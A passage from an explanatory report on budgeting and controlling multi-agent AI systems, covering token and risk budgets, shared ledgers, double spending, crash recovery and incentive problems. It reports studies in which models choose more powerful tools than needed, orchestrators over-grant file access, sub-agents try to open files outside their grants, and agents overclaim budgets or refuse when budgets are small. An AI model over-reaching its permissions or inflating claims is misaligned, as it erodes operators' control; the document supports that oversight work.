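For more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that the model receives as it works. Anthropic calls this a soft hint and says the model may occasionally exceed the budget, for example when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. The documentation doesn't report how often models exceed the budget or by how much. It recommends a separate hard limit on the length of each response, though this doesn't limit the number of responses.

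The countdown counts each piece of text once, however often the software resends it. In Anthropic's example, an agent uses 19,000 tokens of its budget over three calls, but the calls send about 20,800 tokens of input, including the repeats. The gap grows quickly in longer sessions. The 50-step loop reads 2.55 million tokens from a context of only 100,000. The countdown therefore tracks progress through the work better than it tracks cost, and a company that cares about spending needs to meter it separately.

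Anthropic warns that the model may refuse a task, sharply reduce its scope or stop early if the budget is clearly too small. It advises customers to measure their usual token use without a countdown and start with a budget that would cover 99% of tasks. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens, so the feature would reject the 15,000-token share that a proportional contract gave to the writer.

A stated budget and a hard stop work well together. A countdown of the remaining budget prompts the agent to write up its findings before the budget runs out, but a model that is confused or under attack may ignore it. The hard stop works whatever the model does, but it can interrupt the analysis. TokenOps combines both kinds of control when it steers. It switches to a cheaper model, which doesn't require the agent's cooperation, and instructs the agent to answer from what it has, which does.

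The warning also has to come while there is enough money left to act on it. Summarizing unfinished work uses tokens, so the software can't do it once the budget is spent. In the market-research session, a warning at $4 leaves $1, which is probably plenty if the writer has already started. If the researcher alone has spent the $4, the remaining $1 has to cover the customer analysis and the whole report. A company that wants to be sure of a report therefore still has to set aside part of the $5 for the writer before the research begins.

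## Charging for irreversible actions rather than for work

Emailing a report to a client takes one short tool call and few tokens, but the sender can't take it back. Fifty abandoned drafts would use far more tokens without harming the client. Some researchers therefore propose a separate budget for danger, which a session uses up only when an agent gains the power to do something irreversible. Starting another agent still uses compute, but it adds little danger if that agent can't affect anything outside an isolated environment.

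Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls from customers' software, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged each call in isolation, so the figure could miss harmful sequences of calls that each look harmless. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and the share may differ for other work. Still, the figure suggests that a company could closely control irreversible actions without restricting most of the work.

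### Risk as a quantity to spend

Engineers treated risk as a budget before language-model agents existed. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) illustrates a method from 2008 with a racing driver who accepts at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver uses most of the risk budget at the corners.

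A simple way to budget an agent's irreversible actions is to score each action by how hard it is to undo and add up the scores. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for military agents, scores each tool call from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible) and requires a person to reauthorise the agent when the total reaches a limit. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, suggests similar weights: 0 for a search, 0.10 for writing to a version-controlled file, 0.80 for an email and 1.00 for a permanent deletion. With those weights and a limit of 1, an agent could send one email but would need approval to send a second.

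These scores measure how hard an action is to undo, not how likely it is to cause harm. An email to the right client and an email to the wrong one both score 0.80. To limit the chance of harm, the company needs to budget the probability that actions will cause it.

### Progressive Risk Vesting

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes such a budget, called Progressive Risk Vesting. The company first defines the harm it wants to prevent, such as sending customer data to an outsider. Agents without the power to cause that harm belong to the sandbox tree, and agents that have received that power belong to the authority tree. Wang uses the term "activation" for the moment an agent receives it. Agents in the sandbox tree use tokens, but only an activation uses the risk allowance.

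Suppose the company accepts a 1% chance that the market-research session causes the harm. Trusted software called the governor holds this allowance at the root of the tree, where sub-agents cannot copy it. When the writer asks to send the report, the governor:

1. fixes the sender, recipient and text, so that nobody can change them after approval
2. applies any strict rules, such as a list of permitted addresses
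3. obtains a certificate, which is an upper limit on the probability that this email will cause the harm
4. refuses the request if the certificate exceeds the remaining allowance, or deducts it and authorises one email.

If each email's certificate is 0.4%, the first email leaves an allowance of 0.6% and the second leaves 0.2%, so the governor refuses a third. Discarded drafts use none of the allowance. Once the governor has released an email, the writer needs a new certificate to retry, because the first attempt may have reached someone. A person's approval doesn't bypass the charge. An agent can pass part of its allowance to another agent under the same conservation rule that applies to tokens.

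### Why the total stays within the allowance

Let H_i be the event that activation i causes the harm, and a_i the governor's charge for it. Wang requires each charge to satisfy

P(H_i | everything observed before activation i) ≤ a_i

"Everything observed" includes the requested action, the results of earlier activations and the information that led the orchestrator to choose this request. If every charge meets this condition and the charges never add up to more than the allowance δ, the probability of any harm in the session is at most δ. The proof has three steps:

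1. The chance that at least one activation causes harm is no greater than the sum of the individual chances, P(H_1) + P(H_2) + …
2. Each P(H_i) is an average over all the histories that could precede the activation. For every history the probability is at most a_i, so P(H_i) is at most the average value of a_i.
3. The governor keeps a_1 + a_2 + … at or below δ in every session, so the average of that sum is also at most δ.

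The proof doesn't assume that failures are independent or that the number of agents is known in advance. The orchestrator can therefore start another researcher agent halfway through without a new check, which Talluri and colleagues' advance plan would have required.

The bound can overstate the true risk. The difference is small if failures are independent, and Ono and colleagues calculate that a 1% budget then corresponds to a true risk of about 0.99%. It is larger when failures share a cause. If ten emails each carry a 0.1% risk and one shared fault would spoil all ten, the governor deducts 1% although the chance of any harm is only 0.1%. This is safe, but it could stop a session whose true risk is still within its budget.

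### What delayed charging gains

The alternative is to deduct risk whenever an agent starts, in case it later needs authority. Wang shows that, with the same charges and compute limits, any plan allowed under this rule is also allowed under Progressive Risk Vesting. Only agents that have been started can be activated, so charging only for activations can never deduct more risk.

To estimate the benefit, Wang simulated 200,000 episodes in which a parent chose one of several candidates by a noisy quality score. The risk allowance was 5% and each charge was 1%, so charging at the start limited the parent to five candidates. With delayed charging, the best number of candidates was 14, and average utility (the chosen candidate's quality minus a penalty for searching) rose by 5.75%.

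The comparison favours delayed charging because Wang assumes that the other method never refunds the charge for a discarded candidate. With refunds, the parent could eventually try all 14 candidates by testing them in batches and keeping the best one, though delayed charging would still let it test them all at once.

### How selection makes a correct estimate wrong

Suppose half of all draft reports have no chance of causing harm and half have a chance of 2r. A monitor that cannot tell them apart assigns r to every draft, which is right on average. But the orchestrator tends to choose detailed drafts, which are the risky half because they contain customer data. If it sends only those, the true risk of each email is 2r, twice what the governor deducts.

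With r = 0.4%, the governor would allow two emails and record a risk of 0.8%, within the company's 1% limit. The real risk could be almost 1.6%, because the monitor's estimate was correct for drafts in general but not for the drafts the orchestrator selected. Wang warns that an agent system can repeat this kind of selection at every level of delegation.

Statisticians know this problem well. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers it for conformal prediction, which uses past cases to attach error rates to a model's predictions. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery dataset in which more than 30% of the predictions that looked promising were wrong, despite a nominal error rate of 1%.

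Jin and Ren restore the guarantee by using only the past cases that the same selection rule would have chosen. This requires past cases comparable to the new one and a selection rule that can be applied to them. Both requirements are harder to meet when an orchestrator changes its choices in response to what its agents find.

### When authorised agents authorise others

In some systems, an agent with authority can pass it on. An agent with permission to deploy software might start several sandboxed sub-agents and give deployment rights to the best one. Wang defines the authority reproduction number, R, as the average number of agents that each authorised agent authorises. If each agent starts three sub-agents and authorises one in four on average, R is 0.75.

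Let p be the chance that one authorised agent causes harm, and h the chance that nobody in the whole tree does. The tree is harmless only if its first agent is harmless and every branch below it is too. If the number of newly authorised agents follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, this gives

h = (1 − p) × exp(R × (h − 1))

The largest solution between 0 and 1 is the answer, and 1 − h is the total risk:

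| R | Total risk at p = 0.001 | Total risk at p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 1.0 | 4.4% | 0.45% |
| 1.5 | 58.4% | 58.3% |

At R = 0.8, the tree contains five authorised agents on average, so the total risk is about five times p, and making each agent a hundred times safer reduces it a hundredfold. At R = 1, the total risk is roughly √(2p), and the same improvement reduces it only tenfold. At R = 1.5, the improvement barely reduces the risk, because there is a 58.3% chance that the chain of authorisations never ends, and an endless chain will eventually include a harmful agent however small p is.

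These figures assume that the tree can grow without limit and that failures are independent, but real sessions end. With R = 1.5 and a limit of ten generations after the first agent, the tree contains about 171 authorised agents on average. The total risk is then at most 17% at p = 0.001 and 0.17% at p = 0.00001, so safer agents do help. Failures may also share a cause. If 2% of sessions contain a defect that always leads to harm, the risk cannot fall below 2%, even with R below 1.

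The calculation assumes no cap on the system's risk allowance. With a 1% allowance and valid charges of 0.1%, the governor stops after ten activations, whatever the value of R. In the market-research session, the writer authorises no other agents, so R matters much less than the quality of the certificate for the writer's email.

### Where the certificates would come from

The theorem depends on certificates that nobody yet knows how to produce reliably for real agents. Wang assumes they are available and notes that a learned monitor's score alone doesn't meet the condition.

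Some existing methods partly meet this need. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to score the actions of an agent that operates a phone, then uses labelled past cases to choose a cutoff. The user can limit the average rate at which the agent carries out harmful actions to 1%. The guarantee assumes that new cases are statistically interchangeable with the past ones, and it applies only to the average, while Wang needs a limit for each selected request.

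Another obstacle is the amount of labelled data needed. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) applies similar methods to separate parts of a tool call, such as the recipient of an email. With n labelled examples, the smallest risk limit these methods can certify is 1/(n + 1). A limit of 0.4% therefore needs at least 249 examples, which a company that sends one report a week would take nearly five years to collect. For login credentials, the paper's calibration sets had at most 22 examples each, and the smallest limits that could be certified averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model.

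A company could guess its charges instead. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated the effect of wrong guesses on 50 purchasing agents that shared a $250,000 limit on unrecoverable losses. The budget counted dollars instead of probabilities, and trusted software deducted an estimated loss before each purchase:

| Charge for each purchase | Result |
|---|---|
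| Correct | No run exceeded the limit |
| Half the correct amount | 32% of runs exceeded it |
| Four times the correct amount | Agents completed only 5% of purchases by value |

A company would probably notice if excessive charges stopped 95% of its purchases, but it would get no warning if charges were too low, so it should guess high. Even correct charges can become wrong during a session. When a shared event cut the recoverable share of each purchase from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. Wang's theorem allows for related failures, but only if the governor updates its charges to reflect information already revealed in the session.

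### When the sandbox leaks

Wang charges sandboxed agents nothing because outside controls are supposed to make the harm impossible. That is doubtful for the researcher in the market-research session. If the orchestrator passes the analyst's findings to the researcher, the researcher can put customers' names into a search query without the governor recording an activation. To keep the guarantee, the company would have to prevent that transfer or treat the researcher's later searches as activations.

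Delayed charging makes this weakness more important because it encourages a company to start more agents. If each of 14 sandboxed agents had a 0.1% chance of escaping its controls and causing the harm, together they could add as much as 1.4 percentage points of risk that the governor would not record, which is more than the session's whole 1% allowance.

There is no evidence yet from working agents that the approach keeps harm within the limit. Wang's studies use equations and random numbers, and Wang says they don't estimate safety in deployed systems. A proposed test would compare Progressive Risk Vesting with unrestricted spawning and with charging at the start, using coding and banking tasks in isolated environments.

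### Using the rule without the probabilities

Wang's practical advice to search broadly in the sandbox and grant authority sparingly can still be right if the probabilities are wrong. Denying the researcher and the analyst access to email removes two routes to harm, whether the risk of each email is 0.4% or 4%. Neither this restriction nor a limit of one email requires a certificate.

This is a good reason to separate the power to act from the power to search, but the company still has to decide how many irreversible actions to allow. A limit of one is easy to defend for a single report. An agent that handles refunds may need hundreds a day, and choosing its limit requires estimating what each could cost.

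*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) combines pricing with a fallback for actions that don't fit the budget. Reading data has no risk charge but has a separate limit. An email to an outsider counts as an external commitment, and if its charge exceeds the remaining reserve, the software passes the request to a person. For the market-research session, the company could skip the pricing and have someone read every report before it goes out. That requires one decision per session, which a person is more likely to consider carefully than dozens of permission prompts.

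A session with a risk allowance also needs other limits. Sandboxed agents can spend the whole $5 without using any of the risk allowance. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) treats Wang's charge as one possible part of an agent's authorisation, which must also record whether someone has revoked the agent's authority. If the company cancels the writer's permission, the governor should refuse the email even if the full 1% remains.

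## Who keeps the count when several agents spend at once

A budget in tokens, dollars or risk works only if the enforcement point has an accurate record of what is left. A signed token can't supply that record. Suppose the company gives an agent a token with a $100 spending cap, and the agent places a $100 order at each of two online shops that don't contact each other or the company. Each shop verifies the signature, finds the order within the cap and accepts it. Neither shop has made a mistake, but the agent has spent $200, and it could spend $1,000 at ten such shops.

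Designers of digital cash call this double spending. It affects budgets but not permissions, which agents can copy safely.

One remedy is to issue two $50 tokens, one for each shop. Each shop can then keep its own count, but an agent that needs $70 of goods from one shop can't buy them, even if it needs nothing from the other. The alternative is a ledger that both shops check and update before they accept an order.

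In *AgentCap*, any verifier can check a token's signature offline, but a gateway checks current records to see how many calls remain before it forwards a request. The delegation rule requires a sub-agent's budget to be no larger than its parent's. A parent with ten calls could therefore give ten to each of three sub-agents, unless the gateway also counts their calls together.

Chen ties the token more closely to the ledger. Each action's token records a position in the budget ledger and a maximum charge. If circumstances have changed since the software priced the action, or the action now needs a larger charge, the enforcement point refuses the token. The software must then price the action again, switch to a safe alternative or ask a person.

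### A $2 cap that allowed $4

Microsoft ran into double spending while testing TokenOps. A research agent searched the web in a loop and sent its findings over the network to a second agent, which summarised them. The two agents ran in separate processes but shared a session identifier and a $2 budget. Each process kept its own spending counter in memory, starting at zero, so the research agent could spend $2 and the summariser another $2. The system still passed every test because each process correctly applied the cap to its own spending.

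Microsoft moved the counter into one ledger that both processes read and update. When the summariser starts, the research agent's spending has already been subtracted from the remaining budget. If the summariser's first call could use more than what is left, the software halts the session before the summariser spends anything.

The repair adds either delay or inaccuracy. In strict mode, TokenOps reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a network round trip. By default, it reads a local copy and updates the ledger just after the call, so the copy can be out of date. If three agents each spend a cent a second, a copy that is five seconds old can understate spending by 15 cents. An outdated copy is tolerable for a $5 budget but not for a limit of one email, because the session could send two. A company could reasonably use the local copy for model calls and the strict check for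 actions that nobody can undo.

Other gateways have had similar trouble:

- agentgateway's *Budget and spend limits* describes a count that the gateway holds in memory and writes to a database every five seconds. If several copies of the gateway share the database and an operator changes a budget's time window on only some of them, each copy overwrites the usage that the others stored.
- LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* explains that, before version 1.109.0, each copy of the gateway kept its own time windows for per-model budgets unless the company also ran Redis, a shared data store. The copies now share the windows through a database, usually with a delay of up to about 20 seconds.

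Without a database, LiteLLM does not enforce its overall budget. The gateway logs a warning when it starts and keeps serving requests past the limit. If a key has a budget but no database is configured, agentgateway refuses to start. Refusing is safer for the budget, but a company that applies the same rule during an outage will stop every session until the ledger is available again.

### Three sub-agents and a budget of 60

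Microsoft's two agents worked one after the other, so the ledger was current when the second started. Agents that spend at the same moment can exceed a budget even if the ledger has no delay. Suppose the market-research session has spent $4.80 of its $5, and all three sub-agents check the ledger at once. Each finds 20 cents left and starts a 15-cent call, which brings the total to $5.25. The balance was correct when each agent read it, but it didn't include the calls the other agents were about to make.

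Khan reproduced this fault with three sub-agents that each tried to make one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. The budget was 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. The software estimated each call at 31 units, and the actual cost was 23. Khan ran 30 trials of each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Budget | Calls allowed | Units spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared count without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
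| Shared pool with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal split, 20 each | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal split, 33 each | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Three sub-agents shared a pool of 60 units, and each estimated that its call would cost 31. Without a lock, each compared its estimate with the full 60 and went ahead. The calls cost 23 each, or 69 in total, which exceeded the pool. A lock lets only one sub-agent at a time check the pool and reserve money from it. With the lock, the first sub-agent reserved 31 units and left 29, so the software refused the other two. When the first call finished, the software returned the unused 8 units to the pool. With an equal split, each sub-agent had 20 units, less than the estimate, so no call took place.

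The pool could have completed two calls, using 46 units, if the refused sub-agents had waited. The first call left 37 units, enough for a second reservation of 31. A second call would have left 14, too few for a third. Waiting wouldn't have helped under the equal split, because even a perfect estimate of 23 units exceeds each sub-agent's share of 20.

Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so the 30 trials are close to repeats of one event. They show how the fault works, but not how often it happens in practice. Khan also varied the budget and found that the unlocked version overspent only when the three calls together cost more than the budget, so a generous budget can hide the fault during testing.

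LiteLLM, a current product, seems open to the same fault. It checks a session's accumulated spending before each call and adds the call's cost after it succeeds. Its documentation describes no step that reserves money in between, so several simultaneous calls could all pass the check before any of their costs are added.

### What the compiler can guarantee

A careful programmer can write the lock, and Khan's locked versions in Python and Rust both stayed within budget. The Rust library protects against a programmer who forgets it by making a budget an affine value, which a program may use at most once. Khan translated the faulty program into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three.

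Besides this guarantee, a spending cap depends on the cost estimate being high enough and on the provider reporting usage correctly. "At most once" allows a program to discard a budget without spending it. The session then loses that money, but this can't cause an overrun.

The guarantee also holds only within one process. It wouldn't have prevented the TokenOps fault, because each of the two processes could have created its own valid $2 budget. Most of the overruns in Khan's catalogue came from Python frameworks, where the equivalent checks happen only at runtime.

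A system that splits budgets must also rule out negative amounts. *Concordat* (2026), a design for running agents, subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's when the parent hands over work. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent with 100 tokens could hand over minus 50 and have 150 left. The next version fixed this. Khan's library rules out this error by storing budgets as numbers that cannot be negative.

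### The price of a cautious estimate

A reservation protects the budget only if it is at least as large as the final cost, so the software has to overestimate. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, though the median was 2.5 times. In a test with Rig, a Rust framework for agents, an agent had 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents. The software allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, although the agent had spent only 4.04 cents. Reservations in that test averaged 5.64 times the actual cost, or about 1.04 cents per task, which was more than the 0.96 cents left.

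A cent matters much less in a $5 session. Large reservations can still limit how many agents work at once, since $5 covers only 16 simultaneous calls if each reserves 30 cents. Khan cut reservations to 1.0 to 1.1 times the actual cost by having the provider count the input tokens first, but this added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call. Costs are harder to estimate for reasoning models, where the user pays for long internal working they never receive, and Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

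### Calls that may or may not have run

Normally a reservation ends with settlement, when the software replaces the reserved amount with the actual cost. A crash can prevent this. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime, the software that runs agents and controls their access to tools, which handles such crashes explicitly. For an action outside the runtime, such as sending the report, it follows five steps:

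1. Identify the exact action and its target, and check whether the agent may perform it.
2. In a single database transaction, record the intended action and reserve the most it may consume, along with any limited-use permission.
3. Check again that the permissions still hold, then make the call.
4. Record the outcome as committed, failed or unknown.
5. Replace the reservation with the measured usage.

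Each charge counts against the agent and every agent above it, so the writer's usage also reduces what the orchestrator has left.

Suppose the software crashes just after it passes the report to the email provider. When it restarts, what it should do depends on what the database contains:

- If there is no record of an intended action, the software never made the call.
- If there is a record but the software can establish that the call never started, it cancels the action and releases the reservation.
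- If the call may have started, the software marks the outcome as unknown. It treats the permission as used and charges the full reservation unless it has a better measurement.

In the last case the software doesn't send the email again, because the email may have gone out before the crash even though no reply was received. If the company has set up a way to query the provider for a receipt, the software can check whether the email was sent. Otherwise a person has to investigate. That delay is worthwhile for an email to a client but excessive for a one-cent search, where the company might prefer to risk paying twice.

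Settlement can also fail after the email has gone out, for example because the ledger is unavailable. The software can't recall the email, so cancelling the charge would make the ledger show money and permission as available when the agent had already used them. Agent libOS therefore keeps the record of the email and leaves the reservation open until recovery can settle it. For the same reason, when it restarts, it deals with unknown outcomes before releasing old reservations.

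Zhang doesn't claim that every action happens exactly once, because a provider may misbehave and some providers give no receipts to check. The runtime counts logical calls and tokens, not the provider's charges, so a company with a dollar limit has to calculate its spending separately.

### Retries, pauses and copies

Retries can multiply a budget even when no agents run in parallel. Suppose the writer agent has 15,000 tokens and crashes after using 12,000. If the software gives its replacement another 15,000, the two can use 27,000 in total, and a writer that keeps crashing has no overall limit.

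*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources. The defence ties each grant to a part of the task instead of to an agent. The software stores the grant permanently, so restarting or renaming the agent doesn't create another one. The replacement writer would have only the remaining 3,000 tokens. Before issuing a new grant, the software counts tokens already used and calls still in progress. It returns unused tokens to the common pool only after verifying them.

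Interrupted calls are especially easy to leave out of the count. LiteLLM adds a cost to the session after a successful call, and agentgateway charges nothing when the provider doesn't report usage. Khan notes that when software cancels a response partway through, the final usage report may never arrive. A retry policy that cancels slow calls and repeats them could therefore spend money that never appears in the ledger. Charging the full reservation until the bill arrives would prevent this, but the system would then refuse some work that the company could afford.

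A pause shouldn't reset the total. On Anthropic's service, a session that reaches its cap keeps its running total, and any new cap must be higher than what the session has already spent. If the market-research session pauses at $5.02, a manager who wants to allow another $2 has to set the cap at $7.02. LiteLLM's session counters expire after one hour by default, so a session that waits overnight for approval could resume with its full $5 available.

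Copying a session raises the same problem. Agent libOS can save a session's state and start a second session from it. If the copy brought its own budget, the company could pay twice, so the runtime reserves the copy's budget from what the parent currently has. Returning a session to an earlier state doesn't erase the record of outside actions, so an email sent at 10:30 stays on record even if the session goes back to its state at 10:15.

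### One task in ten sessions

Even a perfect ledger for each session doesn't limit a task as a whole if someone can split the task into several sessions. A report on ten competitors could become ten sessions with $5 each, or $50 in all. If each session may send one email, the client could receive ten. If each has a 1% risk allowance, the chance of harm across all ten could reach 10%.

According to Docker's documentation, a new session starts with a fresh budget. Anthropic lets a company set a cap on a deployment, which can start many sessions, but the cap applies to each session separately and doesn't limit their combined cost. An orchestrator that finds its budget nearly spent might start a new session simply because its tools allow it, without anyone intending to evade the limit.

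Trusted software can prevent an agent from getting more budget by starting new sessions if it charges those sessions to the original session's ledger. It can't do this when a person starts ten sessions, because they might be ten separate tasks. That case needs an outer limit, such as a cap per user or per day. LiteLLM offers a per-model budget that covers all of a user's keys, so creating another key doesn't provide more money. Such a cap limits only the spending charged to it. For example, LiteLLM's ordinary personal budgets don't apply to keys that belong to a team.

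Outer limits control money better than they control irreversible actions. A cap of $50 a day still permits ten emails to the same client. To limit such emails, the company could count by recipient instead of by session and allow one report per client per week across all sessions.

### Splitting in advance or sharing a pool

If the company splits the budget in advance, the agents need no shared record while they work. Each agent's software keeps its own count, so a lost connection doesn't stop any of them. But money may go unspent, either because an agent's share was larger than it needed or because the amount left is too small for its next call. If every call reserves 15 cents, the leftover amount too small for another call is less than 15 cents with a shared $5 pool, but can total almost 45 cents with three separate budgets.

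A pool avoids most of that waste but depends on a ledger that is available, up to date and able to check and reserve in one step. It also doesn't divide the money fairly. When Khan ran four sub-agents at once with a shared cap of 5 cents, they spent 4 cents in total. But the pool served requests in the order they arrived, and the sub-agents completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls.

Splitting the budget between agents is better when they run at different organisations or can't reliably reach a common ledger. It also works well when their needs are predictable and each share covers many calls. Pooling the budget is better when nobody can predict which agent will need the money, or when the budget is only a few times larger than one reservation. If a single provider runs all the agents, it can keep the count. Khan considers provider limits stronger than limits in the customer's own software because the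 customer's code can't bypass them. However, they don't cover spending with other providers.

Khan also outlines a middle course but leaves fully building and evaluating it to future work. Each process takes a temporary share of the budget, called a lease, from a central ledger and spends it locally. With leases of 50 cents and reservations of 5 cents, an agent would contact the ledger about once every ten calls instead of before every call. Three agents would tie up at most $1.50 at a time. If an agent disappeared, the ledger would have to treat its lease as spent until someone established otherwise, just as Agent libOS does with an unknown call.

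In the market-research session, all three sub-agents use the company's own gateway and nobody knows how much research the report will need, so a pool with reservations works better. If an outside firm ran the analyst on its own systems, the company would do better to give that firm a fixed $1 than to rely on it to update the ledger before every call.

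## Who gains from asking for too much or reporting too little

A ledger can show that the researcher spent 60,000 tokens, but not whether the work required them. The parties who know more about that often gain from a looser limit:

| Party | What it gains from | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Finishing the task, if its training rewarded that | It claims more budget or power than it needs |
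| Orchestrator | Sub-agents that never fail for lack of access | It grants them too much |
| Person who approves | Getting on with the work | They approve requests without reading them |
| Provider | Every token it bills | It may report too many |
| Attacker | The company's losses | They plant text that sets off useless work |

### What a model's training rewards

A model has an incentive only in the sense that training has made some behaviour more likely, since the model doesn't keep the money it saves. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the score depends only on finishing the task, a model that needs 30,000 tokens loses nothing by asking for 60,000, while one that asks for too few and runs out gets no score. Such training favours large requests even if nobody intended it.

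That doesn't prove that current models inflate their claims. Bai and colleagues found that models underestimated their own consumption, but they were forecasting it, not bidding for a budget. A company that divides a budget by negotiation would reward larger bids.

### Claims that grow

Suppose three agents share 100,000 tokens and need 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000. The orchestrator divides the budget in proportion to their claims:

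share = 100,000 × own claim / sum of all claims

If the first agent claims 60,000, the claims add up to 130,000 and it receives about 46,000. In thousands of tokens:

| Agent | Need | Honest claims | First claims 60 | All claims doubled | All claim a cap of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 46 | 30 | 33 |
| Second | 30 | 30 | 23 | 30 | 33 |
| Third | 40 | 40 | 31 | 40 | 33 |

The first agent gets 16,000 tokens it doesn't need, and the other two may run out. If they respond by doubling their own claims, the division returns to what honest claims would have produced. But each agent can still get a larger share by claiming more, whatever the others claim, so the claims can keep growing until they no longer show how much each agent needs.

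A cap on claims limits how much an agent can gain by exaggerating. With a cap of 40,000, the first agent could get only about 36,000. But if all three agents claim the maximum, they get equal shares, which leaves the third agent short. Choosing a better cap for each agent would require knowing what each one needs.

Returning unspent tokens works better, because it doesn't depend on honest claims. If the first agent spends 30,000 and returns 16,000, that just covers what the others lack. But the first agent has to stop at 30,000 and return the rest before the others stop, and a researcher can nearly always find another page to read. In their proposal for elastic privilege, Parkinson and colleagues recall a similar worry that employees might spend their whole access budget before the period ended to avoid losing what was left. A company that bases the next session's budget on what the last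 one spent would reward the same behaviour.

The company could also penalise poor estimates. If it penalises the gap between an agent's claim and its spending, the agent can close the gap by doing useless work. Comparing the claim with what similar tasks have used would be safer. The penalty should reflect how much harm each kind of error does. If an agent loses nine points for each token it is short and one for each token it leaves unused, its best claim is the amount that would be enough in 90% of cases.

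Even a well-designed penalty needs a way to change behaviour. Older schemes for employees relied on people saving their budget to avoid an audit, which became more likely if they exhausted it quickly. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent does not fear audits. A developer can build the penalty into training, but a company that rents the model can only record which combinations of model and prompt overclaim, and lower the caps for those combinations.

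### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

Researchers have measured over-reaching more directly for permissions. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three with wider powers. Any one of the six can complete the task. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the company's database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and the agent has five turns.

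One study of eleven models measured how often an agent used a powerful tool when there was still an ordinary one it hadn't tried. Six models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, with the highest rate at 64.9%, and three did so in less than 10%.

Most of this over-reaching seems to be a reaction to failure. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. This pattern is more consistent with training that pushed the model towards finishing the task than with a preference for power for its own sake.

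Training against harmful requests didn't reliably help. It cut one small model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues then trained other small models with a reward that ranked success with ordinary tools highest and penalised early use of powerful ones. One model's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Models can apparently learn to use permissions sparingly, but only if the training rewards it.

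Telling an agent how powerful each tool is has a weaker effect. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios with eight models. They added a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description but didn't enforce a budget, so they tested only part of the elastic-privilege proposal. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models, were:

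| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege and cost | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The cost labels halved early use of powerful tools but hardly changed eventual use. With the labels alone, the agent often tried each ordinary tool once and then switched to a powerful one, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. The original measure doesn't count these cases. With no guidance, Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on that measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

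A low score can also mean that the agent gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-reached early in 1.5% of scenarios but finished only 19.9% of the tasks. When it didn't finish, it had usually stopped after three errors and reported the problem. A company might well prefer that to an unauthorised database change, but it would still have to finish the work. Newer models may behave differently from those tested.

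### Orchestrators that grant too much

An orchestrator chooses permissions for other agents. If its training rewards only completed tasks, its score drops when it denies an agent access to a file it needs, but not when it grants access to extra files.

Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *ClawArena-Team*, tested twelve models as orchestrators in 41 simulated workplaces. Each orchestrator could read only text and open only part of the files, so it had to delegate. It created sub-agents from a fixed set of models and chose the tools and files each could use. For each sub-agent, the benchmark calculates

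file precision = files opened / files granted

Under every orchestrator, sub-agents opened on average less than half the files they could reach. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average, at 49.2%. Tool precision was higher, between 67% and 80% for the eleven stronger models. Sub-agents also tried to open files outside their grants, from an average of 0.48 times each under GPT-5.5 to 5.78 times each under DeepSeek V4 Pro.

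Xiong and colleagues report that generous grants didn't improve task completion. They base this on the pattern of results and on individual failures, not on an experiment that narrowed the grants. Each model completed only one full run, so small differences between models mean little.

The precision measure also wrongly counts every file a sub-agent opened as one it needed. If the analyst finds the right price in the first of two customer files, its grant scores 50%, although nobody could have known which file to withhold. An orchestrator trained to maximise this score could tell its sub-agents to open every file they are granted.

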